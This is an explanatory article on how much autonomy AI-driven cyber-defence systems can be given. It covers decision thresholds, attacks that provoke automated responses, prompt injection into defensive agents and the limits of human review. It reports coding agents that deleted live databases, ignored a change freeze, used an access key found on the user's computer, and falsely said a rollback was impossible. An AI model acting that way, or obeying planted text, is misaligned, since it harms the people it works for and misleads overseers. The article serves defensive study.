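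Every permission also expires. If the accountable person doesn't renew it in time, any action above L2 drops back to L2. A change of AI model is a reason to reconsider the permission early. Expiry prevents an organisation from relying for years on a decision nobody remembers, but it could also leave a small company unprotected at night, because an overlooked renewal would send every isolation request to an analyst who isn't there.

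### How sure the software has to be

Neither framework specifies how certain a detector must be before software acts. Decision theory's answer is that when two errors do unequal harm, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected harm, even if another is more likely to be correct. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) applied this principle to intrusion detection.

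Let p be the probability that an alert is about a real attack, F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and D the cost of failing to act on a real one. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not acting = p × D

Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × F is less than p × D, which is the same as

p > F / (F + D)

The costs below are invented. The last two rows assume that an alert has a 58% chance of being real, which is the precision in the best case of Axelsson's example.

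| | Laptop | Central login server |
|---|---|---|
| F, acting wrongly | $200 | $2,000,000 |
| D, failing to act on a real attack | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Threshold | 1% | 80% |
| Expected cost of acting | $84 | $840,000 |
| Expected cost of not acting | $11,600 | $290,000 |

So the same stream of alerts justifies isolating the laptop automatically but not the login server.

Wrongly isolating the login server costs more than missing an attack on it, because D includes only the net loss that isolation would have prevented. Isolating the server locks out the staff whether or not the intruder is real. If a successful attack would cost $2.5 million and the lockout costs $2 million, isolating the server during a real attack saves only $500,000.

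Under the formula, making an action easier to reverse can do as much to justify automating it as improving the detector. If the organisation tests a way to restore the login server within minutes, F might fall to $100,000. With D unchanged, the threshold drops from 80% to 17%, so alerts that are right 58% of the time are accurate enough for automatic action.

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) reaches a similar result for attacks that unfold in stages. It compares the loss from each response with the loss from a completed intrusion. When attempts alone do no harm, the best policy under attack is to reset the system if the loss from resetting is small, to use a defensive measure if only the measure's loss is small, and to wait if both losses are large.

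### What the formula leaves out

In practice, software that doesn't act immediately usually asks a person. If that person always decided correctly, which reviewers don't, the harm from waiting would be only what the intruder does in the meantime. Call this W, and put it in place of D:

p > F / (F + W)

If an analyst answers within a minute and the intruder can do only $50 of harm to the company in that time, the threshold for isolating the laptop rises from 1% to 80%, so it is better to ask. At 3 a.m., with nobody on duty until morning, the harm from waiting (W) may be close to $20,000, and the threshold falls back to about 1%. The same action could therefore need approval during the day and be automatic at night. Kang and colleagues' example envelope instead allows automatic action during supervised operation, when someone can intervene. Which is better depends on whether a wrong isolation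 does more harm when nobody is around to reverse it. It probably doesn't for an office laptop at night, but it might for a hospital computer.

The costs are hard to know. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system that chooses responses to intrusions, assumes that organisations lack reliable values for their assets and records of past intrusions, and instead rates costs on a scale from low to high. Rough figures can still be enough to decide the easy cases. If F for the laptop were ten times higher and D ten times lower, the threshold would be 50%, still below 58%. The decision for the login server is less certain, because it would change if a wrong isolation cost less than about $690,000 instead of $2 million.

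The probability p is uncertain too. A precision of 58% is an average over all alerts, and some alerts deserve much more confidence than others. An organisation could measure its highest-scoring alerts separately and perhaps find a group with precision above 80%. But few of the organisations in Bromiley's survey tracked their AI's error rates, so most couldn't yet apply the formula.

The formula also treats each decision separately. Losing the use of one laptop may cost a hospital $200, but if the software wrongly isolates 8,000 computers in a morning, the harm is far more than 8,000 times $200, because staff can no longer borrow a colleague's machine or reach the patient records. McAfee's update caused trouble on that scale at the University of Michigan. Zeltser's limit of five workstations addresses this problem, and any envelope based on the formula should have such a limit.

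### Whether a second model is an independent check

Ghanem's rule allows more autonomy for actions that can be checked independently. An organisation might have a second AI model check a patch or firewall rule that the first one wrote. As with two detectors, this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Ghanem proposes to measure this with a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = observed escape rate / (flaw rate × miss rate)

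The flaw rate is the share of the first model's work that is flawed. The miss rate is the share of flaws the checker overlooks when someone else has planted them. The escape rate is the share of all work that is flawed and still passes the check.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's patches are flawed and the checker misses 20% of independently planted flaws. If the two models' errors were independent, 10% × 20% = 2% of the patches would be flawed and still pass the check. If the organisation finds that 5% do, the ratio of actual to expected failures is 5 / 2 = 2.5, because the checker misses half of the first model's flaws but only a fifth of the planted ones. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the checker finds this model's flaws more reliably than planted ones.

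Ghanem wants a checker's ratio to be close to 1 before it counts towards higher autonomy, but the ratio alone isn't enough. A checker that misses 90% of all flaws, whoever made them, has a ratio of 1, yet 9% of all patches are flawed and get past it. With the checker whose ratio is 2.5, that escape rate is only 5%. An owner deciding on an envelope should look at the escape rate first, then use the ratio to judge whether a different checker would lower it.

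Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio for each kind of flaw and again after every change of model. This takes a lot of data. If 1,000 patches included 50 escapes, spread evenly over ten kinds of flaw, each ratio would be based on five escapes. An attacker who obtained the set of planted flaws could also learn what the checker misses.

Some evidence indicates that the problem is real. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. However, other work suggests that combining models gives less than half the gain expected if they failed independently. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the same holds across models that build, defend and attack a system.

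Tools that aren't learned models, such as a program that feeds software random inputs to find crashes, may provide a more independent check. They would help mainly with patches, because intrusion responses have no equivalent test.

### When people misjudge what they can undo

Both frameworks depend heavily on knowing which actions are reversible, and two accidents with coding agents show how easily people and software get this wrong. Both agents had the kind of access a defensive agent would need, though neither accident involved a defensive system.

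In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Its messages then wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

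Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Ghanem draws two lessons. The damage was limited because someone could reverse the deletion, not because of the instruction the agent had received, and a human answered for it publicly. The first lesson matters more for defence. Replit's separation of the databases is closer to an envelope than a written instruction not to touch the live system, which isn't one because nothing enforces it.

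The agent mistook its own reversible action for a permanent one. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost. This error is a reason not to let a defensive agent decide whether its responses are reversible.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The hosting company, Railway, already gave anyone who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it, according to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent had found an access key on the user's computer and sent the command through Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. An administrator who had tested the undo on the website would have classed deletion as reversible, which was wrong for the route the agent took.

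PocketOS's backups disappeared from view along with the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the founder's complaint that they were stored on the same volume as the live data. Railway later recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. But the recovery could not undo the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

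Zeltser ignores backups when classifying an action. That would have helped here, because the deletion would still have been classified as a deletion whatever anyone believed about the backups. A technical safeguard is to test the undo by the same route the agent will use. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design for a defensive agent that can take only reversible actions when working alone and must write a script to reverse each action it proposes. The design also tests each action on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates web addresses. If the copy is up to date, this would catch some combinations of individually harmless actions, such as isolating the main server and then its backup.

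### An untested framework

Ghanem reports no experiment and calls the article's central claims hypotheses. The values in Zeltser's sample matrix and the scenarios in Kang and colleagues' paper are invented. Several people arrived at similar schemes, but this is only weak support because they draw on much of the same older work, especially a model from 2000 that sets levels of automation separately for each function. Nobody has shown that organisations that set autonomy action by action suffer fewer intrusions or outages than those that require approval for everything.

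Ghanem also leaves the meaning of "high" and "low" to each organisation's policy, and concedes that this makes results hard to compare. Two hospitals could follow the rule and still put the same isolation at different levels, one at L2 and the other at L3. The threshold formula narrows this freedom, but only for organisations that can estimate the costs and know how often their alerts are right. Enforcement is a more practical obstacle. Zeltser warns that few products can require approval for one class of action while letting another run without it, and advises organisations to lower any permission they can't enforce.

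The organisation could start with an inexpensive trial in shadow mode, where the software records what it would have done while people continue to decide. After 500 proposed isolations, it could check how many were wrong, how many fell inside the proposed envelope, and how much sooner the software would have acted than the staff did. This would give the organisation its own estimate of p, but to estimate F it would still have to isolate a few computers on purpose and time how long it takes to restore them.

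## Whether attackers can turn automatic responses against the defender

An attacker can cause wrong actions on purpose, but the formula for how sure software must be before it acts treats them as accidents that do an average amount of harm. If a defence isolates any server that seems to be under an intruder's control, an attacker who can fake the signs can have a shop's healthy server isolated, and can choose the shop's busiest hour to do it, when the mistake does the most harm.

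If the response is automatic, an attacker who provokes a false positive can make the defence shut down a service or delete evidence before a person checks the alert. Data thieves gain little from this unless it hides their activity. It is more useful to vandals, extortionists and anyone who wants staff to lose patience with a detector and switch it off.

### Forged traffic that gets an address blocked

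Each packet on the internet carries a sender's address, which the sender's own computer fills in. On networks that don't check this address, an attacker can use somebody else's. Any reply goes to the address's real owner, so the attacker can't hold a two-way exchange, but they don't need one to trigger a defence that reacts to a single suspicious packet.

This happened in 2024 to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by routing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that complaints about Tor's servers scanning other networks began on 20 October. An attacker had sent the scans, forging Tor addresses as their source. *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (Osservatorio Nessuno, 2024) adds that the attacker targeted decoy systems and networks whose detection software sends complaints, sometimes automatically,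 to the suspected sender's hosting company. Some hosting companies then suspended or blocked relays.

Investigators found the source and had it shut down on 7 November. A few relays had gone offline temporarily, but Tor's users noticed nothing. The complaints alleged failed login attempts, but gus describes only packets requesting a connection. If the attacker sent nothing else, the complaints were wrong, because nobody can try to log in without receiving replies.

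The harm fell on the relay operators, not on the owners of the detection software. But a company would harm itself in the same way if it automatically blocked a customer's or supplier's address.

Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, in *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), measured how little traffic such an attack can require. Some national censorship systems cut a connection that contains forbidden content, then block the two computers from communicating, usually for under three minutes. The researchers forged forbidden requests between computers they controlled, across the borders of China, Iran and Kazakhstan. In China, four packets every three minutes could maintain the block indefinitely for one type of service. Iran's system required 728 packets a second and Kazakhstan's 1,093, presumably because both block a much narrower combination of connection details each time. Even that is only about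 half a megabit a second. The attacker generally had to be on the same side of the censor as the victim.

The usual remedy is to block an address only for traffic its owner must have sent. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a guide to intrusion prevention, warns that blocking addresses over traffic outside an established connection lets attackers shut out legitimate users. Many of the censorship systems tracked connections, but too loosely to stop the forgeries. Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, summarises one suggested repair as checking the numbers that both computers use to keep their packets in order. A forger who can't see the replies would have to guess those numbers.

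This check doesn't help when the attacker and victim really share an address, as customers of the same mobile network may. In that case, blocking only the suspicious connection does less harm than blocking the address.

### Signature generators that learn from the attacker

Some defences automatically generate signatures for worms, which are malware that spreads between computers by itself. They collect samples of a worm, compare them with normal traffic, and block messages containing byte strings that seem typical of the worm. Since the worm's author decides what the samples contain, the author influences what the defence blocks.

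*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how an attacker can make a signature generator produce signatures that block traffic the protected system needs. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) shows that an attacker can mislead a signature generator in a similar way even when every training sample is correctly labelled.

One of their attacks targets a naive Bayes learner. Each copy of the worm carries some, but not all, of the strings found in an uncommon kind of normal request. As an invented example, suppose ten such strings occur together in 5% of normal requests, and each copy of the worm carries three of them at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of the worm samples, six times its share of normal traffic. The learner multiplies these ratios as if each string were independent evidence. Suppose also that the code the worm needs to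 work occurs in one normal request in 10,000.

| | Ratio from borrowed strings | Ratio from the worm's own code | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the worm | 6³ = 216 | 10,000 | 2.2 million |
| A normal request of the copied kind | 6¹⁰ = 60 million | 1 | 60 million |

The normal request looks 28 times more like the worm than the worm does. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm therefore also blocks 5% of normal traffic, and raising it enough to spare that traffic lets every copy of the worm through. The attacker benefits in both cases and can choose which kind of normal request is at risk of being blocked.

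This learner already tests each new signature on normal traffic when it sets its threshold, so adding such a test doesn't solve the problem. The test can stop the signature from blocking normal traffic only by letting the worm through. Checking the labels more carefully doesn't help either, because they were already correct.

Fast updates can also fail to stop an attack. Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers. The defence generated signatures from samples of the worm, and each signature required every string the samples had in common. This normally stopped the worm after 4,990 infections. When the worm carried 400 irrelevant strings and dropped one after each new signature to evade it, the worm infected 330,000 computers, even though the simulation delivered every update instantly.

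They suggested using learning methods that tolerate hostile samples, collecting samples from a source other than the attacker, and analysing what a string does in an attack. *LISABETH* presents a later signature generator and claims, based on tests with synthetic worms, that the generator resists poisoning better.

These are old research systems, so the figures don't carry over to current products, but any defence that learns from attackers' files is still exposed. Trident's rules, for instance, come from a month's malware. Discarding rules that match harmless programs protects those programs, but it might also let an attacker get useful rules discarded by copying parts of popular software into malware. Trident's other two detectors would still vote.

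### Harmless files that look like malware

Bar and Cohen (2023), researchers at the security company SafeBreach, found in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* that a stranger could make antivirus software delete an organisation's own files. For this to work, the software had to recognise malware by a short string of bytes, scan files in which a server stores text from outsiders, and remove suspicious files without human approval.

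Servers store such text all the time, for example when they log a visit or register a new user. The researchers reduced known malware to 15 characters that still triggered Microsoft Defender. Once a server had recorded those characters, Defender removed the whole log or database that contained them. The same string worked against Kaspersky's product on Linux servers. In later tests, Defender deleted its own record of past detections.

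Other products did better. Avast and AVG scanned only certain file types, and Trend Micro's product reacted only if the string came at the very start. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, weren't vulnerable to this method. That favours machine learning, but only against this attack. To fool a learned model, an attacker would need features that make a harmless file look malicious, the reverse of what the Cylance researchers found.

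*Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers* (Yair, 2022) presents an earlier SafeBreach project that exploited the deletion step instead. An attacker who already had an ordinary user's access to the computer used a gap between checking and deleting to make the security product flag one file as malicious but delete a different one. The deleted files could include system files, which the computer needs to start. A better detector wouldn't have helped, since the detection was correct. eSecurity Planet lists six of the 11 products Yair tested as vulnerable, including SentinelOne's. The vendors worked with SafeBreach on fixes before publication.

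Both projects' results came from the laboratory, not from real incidents. The flaw in Defender was still hard to fix. Microsoft's first fix, in April 2023, protected most databases but left web server logs exposed, and the researchers got past the second fix as well. Bar and Cohen (2024), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, quote Microsoft's reply that it had reduced the risk and that customers could turn off automatic actions. Microsoft considered its approach a good balance between the risk and what users expect. Kaspersky didn't regard the problem as a security vulnerability but planned improvements.

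### Gradual poisoning of a detector that retrains itself

A detector that retrains on recent traffic gives attackers repeated chances to shape it. Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual poisoning may be hard to notice because each step is small.

Suppose a hypothetical detector raises an alert when a computer uploads 20% more data than on its busiest accepted day, and retrains every night on the activity it has accepted. An intruder who increases uploads by 15% a day can reach a hundred times the original daily amount after 33 days without triggering an alert.

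Poisoning can also make the detector block legitimate users. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that learns to reject many legitimate web connections. An automatic response can make this worse if the detector is retrained on everything it has blocked as examples of malicious traffic. After an attacker provokes a few blocks, the next version learns to block similar traffic without further action from the attacker. If customers share a model, as in Hoffman's example, the attacker may be able to do this from another customer's network.

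Barreno and colleagues proposed testing each retrained detector on a set of known intrusions, variants of them and similar random examples. If the detector suddenly misses many of the intrusions, somebody may have tampered with its training. The set would also need legitimate traffic, to show whether the detector has started wrongly flagging it. Comparing the new version with one from several months ago would be better than comparing it with yesterday's, since slow poisoning changes little overnight.

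They also described how relying more on fixed prior knowledge limits what an attacker can teach a detector, but makes the detector less able to adapt to real changes. Their paper doesn't measure how often poisoning through retraining succeeds.

### AI agents that read what attackers write

An AI agent that investigates alerts reads log entries, emails and files, and attackers write some of that text. A language model receives its instructions and evidence together as text, so a sentence in a phishing email may work as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

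Attackers can plant text to make something malicious look safe, for example by describing malware as an approved company tool, or to incriminate something harmless, for example by claiming that the payroll server is attacking its neighbours. If the agent can isolate servers, the second kind of text could make it cut off a healthy server that the defender needs. The text needn't contain an instruction. A filter that looks for commands would miss a forged log entry that reports an attack, which is the kind of data the agent is supposed to read.

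Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agents and security and found that most attacks on agents succeed without access to the model's internals. Most attacks target the stages in which the agent reasons and chooses an action. Several studies also found that giving a model tools and autonomy makes it more vulnerable, because its safety training doesn't reliably carry over. These findings cover agents of all kinds, many of them unrelated to network defence. They show that the weakness is widespread but don't measure how often planted text makes a defensive agent take a harmful action.

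Irrelevant text can change a language model's judgement. Ghanem cites an experiment in which models judged whether code was vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these edits weren't instructions planted by an attacker, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

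Researchers could measure the effect of planted text by running a current agent on the same incidents with and without it, and counting changed verdicts separately from changed actions. They would also need to repeat the runs without planted text, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If the agent changed its action in 3% of those repeats and 8% of the runs with planted text, the text would account for about five of the eight percentage points.

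Even a low success rate could matter, because an attacker can send many emails with almost no effort, and each one raises the chance that at least one will work, as in evasion.

### Expiry and limits on repetition

Expiry limits the harm from a single mistake. If a block lasts L minutes and an attacker provokes a new one every T minutes, the share of time that the address is blocked is

L / T, up to a maximum of 1

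An attacker who triggers a 30-minute block every half hour can keep the victim blocked all day, rather than for the 2% of the day that a single block would last. The censorship systems in Bock and colleagues' experiment had short expiry times, but an attacker could still keep the block in place. In Iran and Kazakhstan, the timer also restarted whenever a matching packet arrived, so the victims' own attempts to reconnect prolonged the block. An expiry time should therefore run from the original event, regardless of what arrives afterwards.

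Automatic blocks also need a limit on repetition. Allowing three 30-minute blocks per address each day caps the lost access at 90 minutes a day. But an attacker who controls a computer behind that address could use up the three blocks early and then attack without being automatically blocked again that day. Similarly, if an action envelope allows at most 50 blocked addresses at once, an attacker could forge suspicious traffic from 50 addresses and start the real attack from another.

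When an automated defence reaches a limit, it should therefore alert a person and keep recording what it would have done. A small organisation with nobody on duty at night has to decide in advance whether it would rather risk an outage or an intruder.

### How a protected list becomes a way in

An organisation can also list things that its software must never block or delete. Microsoft's second fix for Defender did something similar by exempting files whose contents had the structure of a certain type of database.

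Bar and Cohen found two problems with it. A database that departed slightly from the expected structure could still be deleted. Worse, when they gave a known malicious script the expected outward structure, Defender no longer detected it. The Cylance researchers suspected that an exception meant to prevent false positives had similarly created a false negative in their case.

The exception depended on features that anyone could copy, and it switched off detection along with deletion. A safer list would identify a database by its location and owner, which the defender controls, and would prevent only the automatic action. Defender could still raise an alert about the file for a person to review. Such a list would give an intruder who took over a protected server some extra time, but the intruder could still be detected.

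### Confirmation from a second source

Requiring a second piece of evidence before acting helps if the attacker can't forge both. The complaints about Tor came from many networks, but a single attacker had provoked them, so they weren't independent evidence. The relays' own traffic was better evidence. Osservatorio Nessuno reports that an early analysis found most of the relays weren't making the kind of connections described in the complaints.

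Confirming a threat before acting on it slows the response. In 2013, China's national firewall automatically blocked the addresses on a list of volunteers' servers published by VPN Gate, a project that helps people get around censorship. The developers then added the addresses of important, unrelated services to the list. According to Lantern's summary of their paper, the firewall blocked every added address within 30 minutes. Its operators later made it verify addresses first, which made blocking much slower. This happened on a live system, although the people provoking the false positives were the ones it was meant to censor.

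Requiring a second source to confirm an attack also means missing more attacks. If one sensor detects 95% of intrusions and another detects 90%, and their misses are independent, both will detect only 85.5%. Requiring confirmation may not be worthwhile for a laptop that is easy to reconnect, but it makes more sense for a central server, where an attacker who provoked isolation would do far more harm.

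### Keeping reading apart from acting

The designer of an AI agent can separate the part that reads the attacker's text from the part that acts. One model reads an email and fills in a form with a few fixed fields, such as the type of threat and the computer concerned. A separate program, which never sees the email, checks the form against the action envelope and decides what to do. Text planted in the email then can't make the agent run an arbitrary command.

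An attacker can still cause the model to fill in the form wrongly. If the form names a healthy server as compromised and the envelope allows isolation, the server goes offline. Separation limits which actions an attacker can provoke, but the defender still needs a second source to check the form's claims.

Shahriar and colleagues found no single defence for agents that did well on robustness, coverage, overhead and scalability all at once. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computing. Most of the systems they surveyed still used one agent to both plan and act, so separating the two isn't yet standard.

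Ghanem argues that the power to stop such a system must lie outside it, because an attacker who has poisoned or fooled a model has also compromised every check that relies on that model. For example, a simple counter could pause automatic isolation once 20 computers have been isolated within an hour. An attacker could try to trigger the pause too, so somebody has to choose the limit and decide what happens during the pause.

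### How much reversibility helps

Undoing an action quickly reduces the harm from each provoked mistake, but the attacker decides how many there are. Let k be the number of times the attacker triggers the action, h the harm per hour while it is in force, t the hours until somebody or something reverses it, and u the harm that reversal can't repair. Then

total harm = k × (h × t + u)

Suppose isolating a shop's server costs $1,000 an hour, restoring it takes six minutes, and each interruption permanently loses $50 in orders. One false isolation then costs $150, and a hundred in a day cost $15,000 and keep the server offline for ten hours. Cutting the restoration time to one minute reduces the day's loss to about $6,700, of which $5,000 is lost orders. Even faster restoration could save at most about $1,700 more, so any larger saving requires limiting the number of false isolations.

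Some of the actions that attackers provoke also damage the means of reversing them. Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024) reports that the security tools couldn't reverse the deletions. A backup made after the planted text arrived would also contain it, so the antivirus software might delete the restored database again. Yair's method could delete the quarantine folder, where a security product keeps the files it has removed, and two popular recovery programs couldn't bring back the wiped files. Reversing a deletion therefore requires a copy that the defensive software can't delete, and somebody has to remove whatever triggered the deletion before restoring that copy.

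Ghanem requires that actions inside an envelope be reversible within a tolerable time. The same condition should apply to the total interruption an attacker could cause in a day. Each thirty-minute block triggered by forged traffic would meet the condition on its own, but together the blocks would not if an attacker could keep renewing them all day.

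## Whether human review catches the machine's errors in time

Many safeguards against errors that adversaries provoke depend on a person to approve isolating a system, look for a second source or take over when the software reaches a limit. These safeguards work only if that person notices the error early enough to prevent harm.

Checking 1,000 proposed actions a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Three analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend about 86 seconds on each. That is long enough to see that the software has proposed isolating a laptop, but probably not to find out whether an intruder is using it.

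An organisation could require approval for only the 100 most consequential actions. At five minutes each, one analyst could review them in a little over eight hours. The organisation could also let software collect the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that two researchers developed while sorting alerts in a security operations centre. Analysts there kept gathering evidence from the same systems, so the assistant gathers it and drafts a report, and the analyst makes the decision. If that cut each review to one minute, 1,000 reviews would take about 17 hours. But the analyst would then rely on the assistant to pick the right evidence.

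### Why attention and skill fade

Even with enough time, people are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

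Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn how. Operators who controlled a plant manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An analyst woken at 3 a.m. by an approval request has had no such preparation, and an average intruder could reach a second computer in the time that preparation would take.

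Requiring human approval only for rare, consequential actions saves time but leaves people out of practice at judging them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Similarly, analysts could investigate some alerts each week without AI. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

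*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later experiments and found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Most analysts have competing tasks all day. According to Ghanem, the review found that the effect occurs in experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't reliably prevent it.

Recent evidence from software development suggests that people can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak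 evidence of inattention.

Hyrax, a software vendor, reports Anthropic's finding that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%, and its performance didn't decline.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review as the default on most plans. A fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each method wrongly stopped, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Programmers who want to finish a task may be less suspicious than security analysts. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% within a session should seriously worry anyone who plans to have analysts approve hundreds of actions a day.

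Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have disliked a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. That would favour having a person carefully approve an action envelope rather than each action inside it.

### Analysts facing many false alarms

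*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested Axelsson's prediction that staff would ignore a detector with mostly false alarms. The 51 participants, recruited mainly from university computing courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms for one group and 86% for the other.

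| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were about real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Participants who saw more false alarms didn't miss significantly more attacks, but they took 40% longer and most of what they escalated was harmless. Layman and Roden interpret the lower precision (the share of escalated alarms that were real attacks) as worse performance. Much of the difference may come from the base rate of real attacks, because both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. Someone who escalated 80% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms in both groups would have a precision of 76% in the group with fewer false alarms and 34% in the other.

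The experiment doesn't support Axelsson's prediction, but it lasted less than an hour, so it can't show what happens after months of false alarms. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier phishing experiment in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. With many real detectors, as large a share of alerts are false alarms.

### Experiments with AI advice

The best evidence on how professional analysts respond to AI errors comes from a Microsoft trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. The others worked through a queue that the agent had sorted without their knowledge.

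The agent had classified all 25 emails correctly, so Bono reversed two of its verdicts to see how analysts handled mistakes. One malicious email was now labelled "not malicious", with plausible reasons supplied for that verdict, and one harmless email was labelled "malicious". The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

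| The agent's verdict | Analysts right, with the agent | Analysts right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 46% | 52% |
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked alone. Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant. Analysts with AI took 50.5 seconds per email and those without it took 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

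The agent's verdict may not explain the whole gap. Analysts with the agent first saw all the emails it had flagged, so the email it had wrongly cleared always came later, when they may have been tired or expected only harmless mail. The control group saw the emails in random order.

Each queue contained five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. At the rates in the table, analysts would catch about 4.1 of the five malicious emails with the agent's help or alone, but they would wrongly flag 3.2 harmless emails with the agent and 7.1 without it. The agent by itself, with its two planted mistakes, would catch four and wrongly flag one. Human review therefore hardly changed the number of attacks caught, because analysts overruled some of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts as well as some of its wrong "not malicious" ones.

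Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product already closes them without review. That is reasonable for a team with more reports than it can read, but 54% is still more than zero, so even an analyst who trusts the agent too much has some chance of noticing a targeted attack it has cleared.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied people who weren't professional analysts. In one task, 34 participants each judged six emails, and in the other, 24 each judged four network traffic records. They did half of each task alone and half with a language model they could question.

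| | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, F1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion, F1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Across both tasks, participants corrected a mistake after good advice 28 times, ignored good advice 14 times and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one eight times. The models were seldom wrong, so participants had few chances to be misled. In the intrusion task, the model gave a wrong answer in about six of 48 sessions, and in five sessions a participant who had been right adopted its error, so people evidently seldom resisted a wrong answer when they received one.

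In the phishing task, confident wording raised the odds that a participant followed the advice almost fivefold. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, and current models make fewer mistakes. People may not be any better at spotting the remaining mistakes, because they see fewer of them and have less reason to check. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

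### What people know that the system doesn't

The best argument for human review is that people have knowledge of their organisation that a model lacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in or managed security operations centres at 17 organisations. One described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Anyone on the team would have recognised them as backups. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment in which knowledge of the particular network improved people's decisions more than general expertise did.

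Some of the advantage analysts get from local knowledge may be temporary, because an organisation can give the model the same information, such as its backup schedule. About half of the interviewees blamed errors on missing information more than on the model itself. Local knowledge can also mislead analysts. An analyst who had learned to ignore traffic during the backup might miss an intruder copying files at that hour.

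People may also be fooled by different inputs from those that fool a model. Ghanem points out that the small image changes that reliably fool classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and then much less. Altered malware must still do its harm, so an analyst who examines its behaviour may recognise it even if the detector has misclassified the file. The text that the Skylight researchers added to malware fooled Cylance's model, but it wouldn't have hidden the theft from someone watching a password stealer run.

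This helps only if a person looks at the file, and a file that evades the detector triggers no action for anyone to approve. To benefit from people having different weaknesses from the detector, an organisation must ask them to check some of the files the detector has cleared, and Bono recommends dropping those checks.

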